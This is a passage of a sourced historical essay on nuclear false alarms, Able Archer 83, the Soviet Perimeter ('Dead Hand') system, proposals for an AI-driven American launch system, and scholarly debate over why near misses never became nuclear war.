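On a quiet night, Petrov's reasoning gives a chance of attack low enough for him to dismiss the alarm. In a crisis, the same reasoning gives a chance of one in six, which few leaders would ignore. In the earlier example of LeMay's case for preemption, a country did better to strike first once it put the chance of an enemy attack above 40%. By that standard, the alarm alone would justify a first strike in a crisis, and only the clue would lower the chance of attack enough to rule one out.

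Seeing only five missiles may be weaker evidence of a false alarm in a crisis, because Soviet leaders in 1983 feared a small, accurate strike on their command centres. If an officer thought a real attack had a 1 in 10 chance of showing only five missiles, this clue would divide the odds of an attack by only five, and the chance of attack on the night of crisis would be 67%.

A second sensor helps more. If a radar as reliable as the satellites had had time to detect any missiles and found none, the chance of attack in a crisis would fall from 91% to about 9%. But a leader who fears losing his forces on the ground may not wait for the radar. A crisis also produces more signs to misread, because both sides are moving real aircraft and submarines. Nobody knows the prior chance of an attack, so an officer has to estimate it from the news, his orders and the mood of the people around him. If those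 people are frightened, he may believe an alarm he would otherwise dismiss.

### What Able Archer rehearsed

Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practised making decisions and sending messages without moving armies. It closed a much larger series of NATO exercises that autumn, one of which had brought thousands of troops from the United States. The historian Gordon Barrass dated Able Archer to 2–11 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal that had published him, corrected his dates using an American air force report written after the exercise. Miles gives the dates as 7–11 November.

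*The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the war that the staff acted out. In the script, the war had begun in Yemen and spread to Syria and Iran. Soviet forces then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they invaded West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO replied with its own chemical weapons and then with limited nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When these failed to stop the invasion, NATO launched an all-out nuclear attack.

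NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 version had at least four new features, according to chronologies published by the National Security Archive. American officials knew that Moscow was nervous. The National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

Soviet officers had reason to be wary of exercises because their own government had used one as cover for its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, said in a 1981 speech that the agency's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). The KGB and its allies had begun a project called RYaN to detect such preparations. By the time of the Able Archer exercise in 1983, Andropov was the Soviet leader.

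### The Soviet alert and Leonard Perroots

During the exercise, American intelligence saw signs of increased readiness at Soviet air bases in East Germany and Poland and at some missile sites. According to a memorandum by Leonard Perroots, discussed in Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, routine flying stopped, and armed aircraft stood on alert in East Germany.

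Miles writes that Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, feared the worst but told American forces not to match the Soviet alert. Matching it would have been the ordinary response. But if they had done so during an exercise that simulated nuclear war, a Soviet officer who suspected an attack would have had real preparations to report. Schelling described how fear multiplies in this way.

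Perroots took a risk, since American aircraft would have been easier to destroy on the ground if the Soviet Union had attacked. He did not know the full extent of the Soviet measures, and might have chosen differently if he had. He later became convinced that the two sides had narrowly avoided war. In January 1989, shortly before retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he wrote his memorandum to protest that the intelligence agencies had missed the danger.

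### Was there a war scare?

In May 1984 a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies had concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote it, thought they were "just rattling their pots and pans". The agencies gave Perroots the same answer, so the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a body of outside advisers, reopened the question. In a secret report of February 1990, the board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It also found that some Soviet leaders had genuinely believed America was seeking a superiority that might lead it to attack without warning.

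The board wrote in its report that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack, but admitted that the depth of their concern was difficult to gauge. When the government released the report in 2015, the National Security Archive went further and declared that it showed the war scare was real.

Miles argues that there was no war scare and that nearly every account of one goes back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky remembered a telegram of 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases. He read it as saying that preparations for a first strike might have begun. No historian has found the telegram, and KGB officers in Washington did not recall receiving one like it. Officers at KGB stations had to report alarming rumours even when they did not believe them.

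RYaN was still a research project in November 1983, although the board had called it a major factor in Soviet fears. Its designers wanted a computer to weigh signs of war such as full car parks at government offices, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. They did not settle the list of 292 signs until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about the project still had to be made.

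Soviet allies also knew what NATO was doing. An East German military report described the exercise's script in advance and explained that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's view of the real world. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down in September, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said that the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention.

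This is strong evidence against the popular story that Soviet leaders prepared to strike first, but weaker evidence that nobody in Moscow was afraid, because much of the Soviet archive is closed, East German files cannot show everything the General Staff thought, and retired generals have little reason to admit that an exercise frightened them. Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2018 include warnings at Politburo level that NATO's autumn exercises raised the risk of war. Andropov seems to have taken the danger seriously without expecting the United States to attack. He told the head of the East German secret police in 1981 that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war".

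The two sides also disagree about the Soviet alert. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, a summary of the board's report, states that Soviet readiness rose across all forces and fell when the exercise ended. Sergei Akhromeev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, denied that there was a general alert. Missile officers recalled that their superiors had attributed the extra readiness to the national holiday on 7 November.

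Miles's best argument is that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the script turned to nuclear weapons, when the Soviet Union should have been most watchful if it feared a disguised attack. But elsewhere in the same article he gives 7–11 November as the period of simulated nuclear use, so the coincidence is less exact than he suggests.

Perroots's decision not to match the Soviet alert was sound. If the alert was a routine reply to a large NATO exercise, he had no need to match it, and if Soviet commanders were frightened, matching it would have frightened them more. He would have been wrong only if the Soviet Union had already decided to attack, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

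## Automatic retaliation from Perimeter to today

While officers on both sides were dealing with false warnings, Soviet engineers designed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which could launch the country's missiles after an American attack had killed its leaders. They wanted to make retaliation certain. Western theorists had already argued that such a machine could also make a threat more believable, because whoever made the threat could not take it back.

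### A threat that nobody can withdraw

In a game of chicken, two cars speed towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, provided the other driver sees him do it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) apply Schelling's image to nuclear threats in *Delegating Destruction*. A leader can put his forces on alert or delegate authority to officers, but a person still has to choose to fire, an objection Pauly and McDermott had raised to Schelling's theory. A computer does not take the consequences into account unless somebody has programmed it to.

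In the earlier example based on Schelling's formula, a side should concede once the chance of war passes 5%. If it sees a 2% chance that a leader would carry out his threat and a 90% chance that a machine would, it should defy the leader but give way to the machine. But if the machine also has a 1% chance of firing by mistake in each crisis, the total risk of an accidental war over ten crises would be 9.6%. The machine's owner would run that risk even in crises it could have won without the machine.

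Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND research institute, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In the excerpt reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined a device costing perhaps $10 billion, buried thousands of feet underground and linked by computer to hundreds of sensors. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the device would destroy all human life. Provided its code had no errors, it seemed an ideal deterrent against a direct attack.

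Kahn then imagined extending the machine to lesser offences by giving it a list of everything the Soviets must not do. The Soviets would hurry to build their own machine and list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side from building such a machine.

He rejected the device mainly because deterrence might fail, and a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Reliable human control would not be enough, he thought, because no government would pay billions to give a few individuals such power over the world. He thought most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack. He had once worried that some colonel would hear of the machine and write a formal requirement for it, but everyone he told about it found it unacceptable.

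Kahn also described a "Homicide Pact Machine", under which each side would automatically destroy the other if deterrence failed. He thought it had many of the doomsday machine's faults in a milder form. Perimeter was closer to this homicide pact than to the doomsday machine journalists often call it, since it would have fired existing missiles at an enemy that had already attacked.

### How Perimeter worked

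Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises interviews by BDM, a Pentagon contractor, with Soviet officers and officials around the end of the Cold War. Nearly all of the interviewees had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. Political leaders asked the military to make retaliation possible by strengthening missile silos and improving communications. These improvements included the command rocket, which broadcasts launch orders as it flies.

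In a *New York Times* article, Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, described how the parts of the system worked together. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The table combines his account with later ones.

| Step | What would happen | Person or machine |
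|---|---|---|
| Switching on | The General Staff sends a radio bunker part of the codes that unlock the missiles | Person |
| Looking for an attack | Sensors register the light, radiation, ground shock or air pressure of nuclear explosions | Machine |
| Testing contact | The system checks its link to the General Staff | Machine |
| Releasing the order | A small crew in the bunker acts | Person, though accounts differ on how much the crew decides |
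| Sending the order | Command rockets take off and broadcast the launch codes | Machine |
| Launching | Nuclear missiles fire without their local crews | Machine |

The contact test was meant to keep the system from taking the launch decision away from leaders who were still alive. HFUnderground's wiki page *Dead Hand System* says that if the link still worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down. If the link was dead, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty in the bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

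In Blair's account, the bunker then sent the order through a buried antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away. The rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, sending signals that would fire the missiles directly. The Soviets tested this on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow launched a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 took off forty minutes after the rocket and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both and at first saw nothing unusual.

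The test is good evidence that a rocket could carry an order from a bunker to a missile, but much weaker evidence of how the decision to send that order would have been made in a war. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates the start of active duty to 1985.

### How much did the crew decide?

Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. By his description, the crew's job was to operate equipment, but they could still refuse to do it.

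David Hoffman, a journalist at *The Washington Post*, gives the crew a larger role. According to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary on his website of the account in his book *The Dead Hand*, Soviet designers first drew up a fully automatic system but had second thoughts. They built a semi-automatic one, which left the decision to three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground. According to a Kirkus Reviews review of the book, the military had wanted full automation because it feared that human operators might have pangs of conscience.

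The officers BDM interviewed disagreed about whether the Soviets had put an automatic trigger into service. General Andrian Danilevich said they had explored letting sensors launch the command rockets directly, but judged such systems "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Several others said the trigger did go into service, to be switched on only in a crisis.

Hoffman's version seems the most likely. It agrees with Danilevich, and it is compatible with Blair if the mechanical procedures included the final step. Hoffman also had better material than most, since his book relies largely on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who kept detailed notebooks, according to Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. But Katayev was also one of BDM's witnesses on the command system, so the book and the interviews are not fully independent. Danilevich may also have wanted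 to make the General Staff look prudent. Without the system's technical records, nobody outside Russia can rule out that it had a fully automatic setting.

Even if the three officers did have the final decision, they would have had much less information than Petrov, who could wait for the radars. They would have been underground with instruments showing nuclear explosions and a dead line to headquarters, and their superiors had put them there to launch. To refuse, they would have had to believe that the sensors and the dead line were both misleading, or decide that retaliation was pointless even if the attack was real.

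### The claim that it prevented hasty launches

Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had served for thirty years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and on the General Staff, helped build Perimeter and defended it. He told Nicholas Thompson of *Wired* in 2009, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." The quotation appears in the opening of the article, which History News Network reprinted as *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

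He meant that the system gave leaders an alternative to launching on an uncertain warning. A leader who feared dying before he could retaliate could switch Perimeter on and wait (Thompson, 2009). If the radar had picked up a flock of geese, there would be no nuclear explosions and Perimeter would stand down. Nuclear explosions on Soviet soil are much easier to confirm than launches on the other side of the world. Yarynich said the Soviets had the system "to avoid a tragic mistake."

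This is a serious argument, and Perimeter is safer in one respect than launch on warning. But the argument applies only to a leader who worries about losing the ability to retaliate. If he wants to save his cities by destroying American missiles before they take off, as LeMay had wanted to do with Soviet bombers, Perimeter gives him no reason to wait.

Perimeter added to the Soviet policy of launch on warning rather than replacing it. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, had opposed even discussing launch on warning in the 1960s, but BDM's witnesses said that defence leaders later put more emphasis on it. Perimeter may have made leaders calmer about waiting after a warning, but there is no known case of them relying on the system.

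Blair thought nobody could know how great the danger of an accidental launch was, but that it clearly rose in a crisis, when the General Staff would switch the system on. Requiring two signs of an attack reduces that danger only if both are unlikely to be wrong at once. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the sensors wrongly report a nuclear explosion on one night in 10,000 and the link to the General Staff fails on one night in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will happen on about one night in ten million. But one accidental nuclear explosion near the headquarters could set off the sensors and cut the link at the same moment, and the system would then treat the accident as the destruction of the Soviet government.

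Perimeter would also respond to a small attack with what Blair called a massive salvo. President Johnson's advisers had found the same fault in the American instructions for commanders in 1968. Blair considered predelegation the American version of Perimeter, since it applied under similar conditions, with less machinery and with launch authority spread among more people.

A further objection comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because nobody has announced it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film and applies the line to Perimeter, which Moscow had also kept secret. The objection is right that a commitment to retaliate can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. But Yarynich claimed that the system was meant to reassure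 Soviet leaders, which it could do in secret. The secrecy suggests that his explanation is closer to the truth than the theory of commitment.

Perimeter probably still exists. The Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig told Thompson that it was now "just another cog in the machine". General Viktor Yesin, a former commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, has said that it works and has been improved.

### A proposal for an American system

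Lowther and McGiffin, both specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States might need its own automated system because warning time is shrinking. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave a president six minutes, too few to understand an attack and respond.

Lowther and McGiffin first considered other remedies for the lack of time. The United States could help its forces survive an attack, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence indicated that an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to Russia and China, so that both countries faced the same danger and had a reason to negotiate. The remaining option was artificial intelligence that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president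 had already approved, and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI was "no panacea" and that a machine could not learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go. They said their main concern was that somebody deal with the lack of time.

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks about five years after the first article, answered such criticism by arguing that the president would still make the decision, only earlier. After an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the response that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response by itself. A president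 could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy about the switch.

The manual mode has some merit, since presidents do not take part in the regular exercises, and a president who had thought about the choices beforehand might decide better. The automatic mode would be more dangerous than Perimeter in that it would respond to weapons still in flight, while Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions. It would automate launch on warning, and so lose the advantage that Yarynich claimed for Perimeter.

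Lowther and McGiffin proposed several safeguards. In one, algorithms of different designs would assess the same data, and a person would step in if they disagreed. This helps when one algorithm makes an error that the others don't share, but it would not have helped in November 1979, because every algorithm would have received the same simulated attack. They would also keep the cross-check between satellites and radars that exposed that false alarm. But if an attack really left only six minutes, the system might have to fire before a second sensor could confirm anything.

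A leader who chooses a response in advance may judge differently when the time comes. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy decided that the United States would retaliate if a U-2 was shot down, but when one was shot down on 27 October, he held back. A machine programmed to carry out his earlier decision would have attacked the missile site.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputed the threat itself. Russia's new glide vehicle, the Avangard, is slower over long distances than an ordinary long-range missile, so it gives leaders more time. Russia's new nuclear torpedo could not reach the American nuclear headquarters, which is inland in Nebraska. Submarines carrying cruise missiles have been able to threaten Washington for decades. O'Brien thought Russia had built the new weapons to get past missile defences.

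O'Brien also doubted that a computer could understand a nuclear crisis. A Go program always has the position of every piece on the board, but in a crisis the enemy would feed false information to American sensors and then start destroying them, along with the networks that carry their data. People might cope badly with this too, but he saw no sign that a machine would do better.

O'Brien did want AI to help analysts. American intelligence had photographs of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship, loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected them until January 1963. In case an attack cut off the president, he suggested mobile command posts, backup communications, and an Air Force One that could refuel in flight. Submarine captains could also carry sealed letters telling them what to do if the government no longer existed. The letters would be a form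 of predelegation, with its familiar risks, but a captain at sea could spend days finding out whether his country had really been destroyed.

The American government has not adopted the proposal. In 2022 it committed to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use, as ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* recounts.

### Testing whether automation makes threats work

Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter an attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use the same kind of machine to get its way. They ran three survey experiments in Britain, which has nuclear weapons and leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia.

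Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he keeps the final decision, while in the other he announces that a computer will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirm his order in both versions, and in the second they also confirm that the automatic system is on.

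| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the estimated chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | None found (about 39% in both versions) |
| Effect on support for defying Putin | Down | Down slightly, but possibly by chance | Down about 9 points |
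| Effect on fear of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | None found |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of the others. Even so, total support for defying him remained between 42% and 47%. The second study left out a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision, in case that wording had been too strong.

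*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, reported that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first study clearly found both effects. The second found that the threats were more credible, and the third found that politicians were more willing to back down even though they did not think a nuclear attack was more likely.

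The commitment argument predicts that people give way to a machine when they believe it is more likely to fire, but the answers from members of parliament fit that prediction poorly. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The members may also have thought that retreat would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was unprecedented. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither.

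A survey of this kind can isolate the effect of automation. Everyone in the two studies of the public read the same story except for the description of who would decide to launch, so the difference in their answers must come from that description or from chance. No historical comparison of this kind is possible, because no state is known to have used an automatic system to coerce another. The third study is also unusual because it surveyed real politicians, although having each of them read both versions may have drawn attention to the difference.

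Survey answers are weaker evidence of what leaders would do. Most members of parliament will never make such a decision, and none of the 117 respondents faced real casualties, frightened allies or military advisers urging them on. A prime minister could also respond in ways the questionnaire did not measure, such as trying to disable the Russian system before it could fire.

The scenario also told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, which would be uncertain in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this uncertainty could weaken the threat, and suggest that a state might demonstrate its system or announce it publicly. But a demonstration that the system works would not rule out a hidden way for the leader to switch it off, and a leader who feared an accidental war would have good reason to keep one.

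## The dispute over why no crisis or false warning led to nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, despite many crises, false warnings and accidents that might have led to it. Scholars disagree about why. Some credit deterrence or careful procedure, others credit a few individuals or luck, and some think that most of the supposed near misses were never close to war. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because a government can maintain good procedures but cannot count on staying lucky.

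### Deterrence

Governments with nuclear weapons usually say that deterrence prevented nuclear war, meaning that leaders held back because they feared retaliation. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes a strong version of this view, the theory of the "nuclear revolution", in which nuclear weapons suppress the temptation to escalate at every level of a crisis. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved roughly as the theory predicts, since both feared losing control and made concessions.

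*Just Like Yesterday* (2023) discusses four recent books by Mark Bell, Francis Gavin, Brendan Green, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that challenge the theory. These writers point out that nuclear-armed states, especially the United States, have kept competing in ways the theory does not predict. LeMay's plans to catch Soviet bombers on the ground are an early example. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that leaders who remembered the Second World War would have avoided another one even without nuclear weapons.

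Fear of retaliation also cannot prevent accidents. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs of almost four megatons each broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb completed most of its arming steps. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented the explosion. Arms Control Wonk (2019) suggests that a sense of "human connectedness" helped people avert some close calls, but concedes that neither this nor deterrence can explain why such accidents ended safely.

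### Careful procedure

The case for procedure rests on designed precautions such as that switch. In the 1980s Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had far fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest. The researchers credited leaders who put safety first, backups for every important part, and trained staff who could act on the spot and learn from mistakes. NORAD's handling of the faulty chip in 1980 fits this explanation, since officers compared independent sensors and rejected the warning within minutes.

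The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody planned for, and so tightly linked that one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because the design makes them unavoidable in the long run, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each new device is another part that can fail or give a false reading.

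Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons as a hard test of Perrow's theory, since no organisation had better reasons to be careful. In one of his examples, from the night of 25 October 1962, a sentry at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis and assumed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

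In another of Sagan's cases, a backup created a danger of its own. SAC kept a B-52 circling near the Thule radar in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, which is what SAC expected to see at the start of a Soviet attack.

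Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. Defenders of procedure can reply that none of these failures led to a nuclear explosion, let alone a war, and that SAC stopped its routine flights with nuclear bombs after the Thule crash. SAC did learn from its mistakes, but only after a second serious crash in two years.

Later events suggest that the lessons did not last. In August 2007 an American crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and the missiles were missing for 36 hours. Three groups should have checked the missiles after they left storage, but none did so properly. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) write in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London institute Chatham House, that the air force had already identified similar lapses at least four times. They add that nuclear organisations tend to treat safety as a matter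 of culture and blame individuals, which keeps them from learning about faults in the design.

Even a diligent organisation may not know what to check. The sociologist John Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident caused by a reasonable technical assumption that turns out to be false. The moon echoes of 1960 and the sunlit clouds of 1983 caused false alarms of this kind. Procedure could not have prevented these alarms, but officers following it could still check them against another sensor.

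### Individual judgement

The officer who drove onto the runway at Volk Field was improvising. Lewis and colleagues think that such people kept crises and false warnings from leading to nuclear war. They examined thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that individuals had several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol. They call the quality these people showed prudent judgement and distinguish it from trained judgement. A prudent officer recognises how much he does not know and may disobey an order for that reason.

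One of their less familiar cases dates from November 1962. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, had agreed to signal by telephone if the Soviet Union was about to attack. The KGB had arrested him in October and learned of the arrangement. When the signal came, Gervase Cowell, a British intelligence officer in Moscow, correctly judged it fake and took no action.

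The choice of cases weakens the argument. Lewis and colleagues left out the 1961 Berlin crisis mainly because the two sides had escalated deliberately, not through misperception. A list of mistakes that did not lead to war will naturally include many that someone corrected. It cannot show how often people made things worse, or how often war was avoided for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgement.

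Some details are also doubtful. Lewis and colleagues write that Petrov broke protocol by not passing on the alarm, but his superiors already had it. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) states that the four Soviet submarines near Cuba could launch a nuclear attack independently of central command. The captains later described narrower oral instructions, which allowed them to use the nuclear torpedo only if an attack holed the hull.

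The report's practical advice is sounder than its account of Petrov. Lewis and colleagues recommend avoiding large exercises when tension is high and giving leaders more time to decide, for instance by taking weapons off high alert. They also want more people involved in decisions, though they admit that this conflicts with their praise for Petrov, who in their view helped by keeping a false alarm from his superiors.

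### Luck

Benoît Pelopidas, who helped write the Chatham House report, has since put more weight on luck. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) calls an escape lucky when the measures meant to control the weapons cannot explain it, because they failed or had no bearing on the outcome. He argues that scholars have neglected nuclear luck, although political and military leaders have long acknowledged it. Robert McNamara, for example, said in *The Fog of War* that "we lucked out" in the Cuban crisis.

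Submarine B-59 is strong evidence for his view. Four submarines sailed to Cuba, and Arkhipov happened to be aboard the one whose captain lost his temper. In two of the accounts, a signaller stuck in a stairway gave Arkhipov time to intervene. No Soviet planner had arranged either. Arkhipov's calm showed good judgement, but everyone who depended on it was lucky that he was there.

The best reply is that an accidental detail matters only if nothing else would have prevented the disaster. Even if the stairway had been clear, nuclear war would have required Savitsky to order the torpedo fired, his crew to obey, and Kennedy to respond with nuclear weapons. Pelopidas can rightly answer that nobody knows how those people would have behaved, but for the same reason nobody can show that luck was necessary.

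### How close were the near misses?

Bruno Tertrais (2017), a French strategist, goes further in *"On the Brink"—Really?* and denies that there was much to explain. He looked at 37 episodes, twelve of them technical incidents, and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been prudent. In a book reviewed in Nonfiction.fr's *The Past and Future of Nuclear Deterrence*, he has also argued that nuclear weapons themselves helped to preserve peace. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

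The false warnings are Tertrais's best evidence. In 1979 and 1980, bombers would have needed many more orders before they attacked, and Petrov's alarm would have gone through at least three more command centres. If a war could start only after five people in turn made a mistake, and each had an even chance of making it, the risk of war would be about 3%.

This reasoning fails if one person's mistake makes the next person's more likely. If the first officer wrongly reports that an attack is real, the second judges the warning with that report in mind. If the first officer has a 50% chance of erring and each of the other four then has an 80% chance of following him, the risk of war rises to about 20%. Witnesses also disagree about how calm people were. NORAD's briefers said that officers had doubted the 1979 warning almost at once, but Senator Charles Percy, who was at the headquarters then,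 recalled that "panic broke out".

Tertrais, like Lewis and colleagues, thinks that people mostly behaved prudently, but they disagree about whether anyone can rely on that prudence. A fair test is whether someone else in the same position would have done the same. In 1979 and 1980, different officers reached the same conclusion, which supports Tertrais. But on B-59, two officers of equal rank reacted very differently to the same aircraft and searchlights, if the other officers' accounts are right, and in Cuba two generals agreed to disregard an order.

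Tertrais could also consider only the incidents that governments have disclosed. In *Too Close for Comfort*, an article with the same title as the report he helped to write, Aghlani expects that secrecy hides others and asks how long the world can depend on people making the right calls. The political scientist Andrew Bennett thinks that even an incomplete list can help to set a lower bound on the risk. However, each hidden incident would be another occasion on which war might have started but did not, so it could support either side of the dispute.

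### What ten safe endings prove

Suppose there were ten independent incidents, each with the same chance *p* of war. The chance that all ten ended without war is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 90% if *p* is 1%, 35% if *p* is 10%, 5.6% if *p* is 25%, and about 0.1% if *p* is 50%. Ten incidents without war therefore make it very unlikely that the risk was 50% each time, but this record is consistent with either a negligible risk or a serious one. If *p* is 10%, the chance of at least one war in the next ten incidents is 65%.

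By Bayes' rule, the record should change people's minds only a little. Someone who at first thought that risks of 1% and 10% per incident were equally likely should, after ten incidents without nuclear war, still see a 28% chance that the risk was 10%, and a 72% chance that it was 1%.

The incidents were not independent either. Three of the thirteen on the Chatham House list took place during the Cuban crisis, when the same two leaders were trying to avoid war. At the extreme, if one common cause decided how all ten incidents ended, they would amount to a single trial, and the chance that none led to nuclear war would be 75% even if *p* was 25%.

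The ten incidents were also not equally dangerous. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen wrote that Kennedy had put the chance of war in October 1962 at between one in three and even. If the Cuban crisis carried a one-in-three risk and the other nine incidents carried none, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was two in three. Tertrais would then be right about nine of the incidents, but the Cuban crisis would be enough to justify the alarm.

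Counting years without nuclear war instead of incidents avoids the argument over what qualifies as a near miss, but it doesn't give a more precise estimate of the risk. If the annual risk of nuclear war were a constant 1%, the chance of 81 years without one would be 44%. At 3%, it would still be more than 8%. A general nuclear war might also have left nobody to write its history, so scholars would probably find no such war in the record whether the risk had been high or low.

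Very small risks are even harder to confirm from experience. Lewis and colleagues cite a 1955 American army study that set the acceptable chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion in the United States at 1 in 100,000 a year. It would take about 300,000 years without an explosion to be 95% confident that the true risk was that low. Engineers can estimate such a small risk only by analysing the bomb's parts, and if they overlook a way for the parts to fail together, their estimate will be too low.

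### Why people remember restraint

If Savitsky really called for the nuclear torpedo, his order was as much a human judgement as Arkhipov's response. Yet people remember the incident as the story of how Arkhipov saved the world. A story about someone preventing a disaster has a hero, and it can be told as though the disaster would otherwise have been certain, while rashness that comes to nothing usually leaves little to describe.

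The sources add to the imbalance. Lewis and colleagues point out that officers responsible for mistakes are unlikely to talk about them in public, and that governments withhold embarrassing papers. Only the recollections of the officers involved showed who had decided to shoot down Anderson's plane. An officer who held back has less to hide, although Arkhipov kept quiet about his part.

Some restraint also goes unnoticed, such as that of the officers in NORAD's routine conferences who correctly found that there was no attack. People tend to remember cases with a frightening alarm, especially if one person seems to have acted alone.

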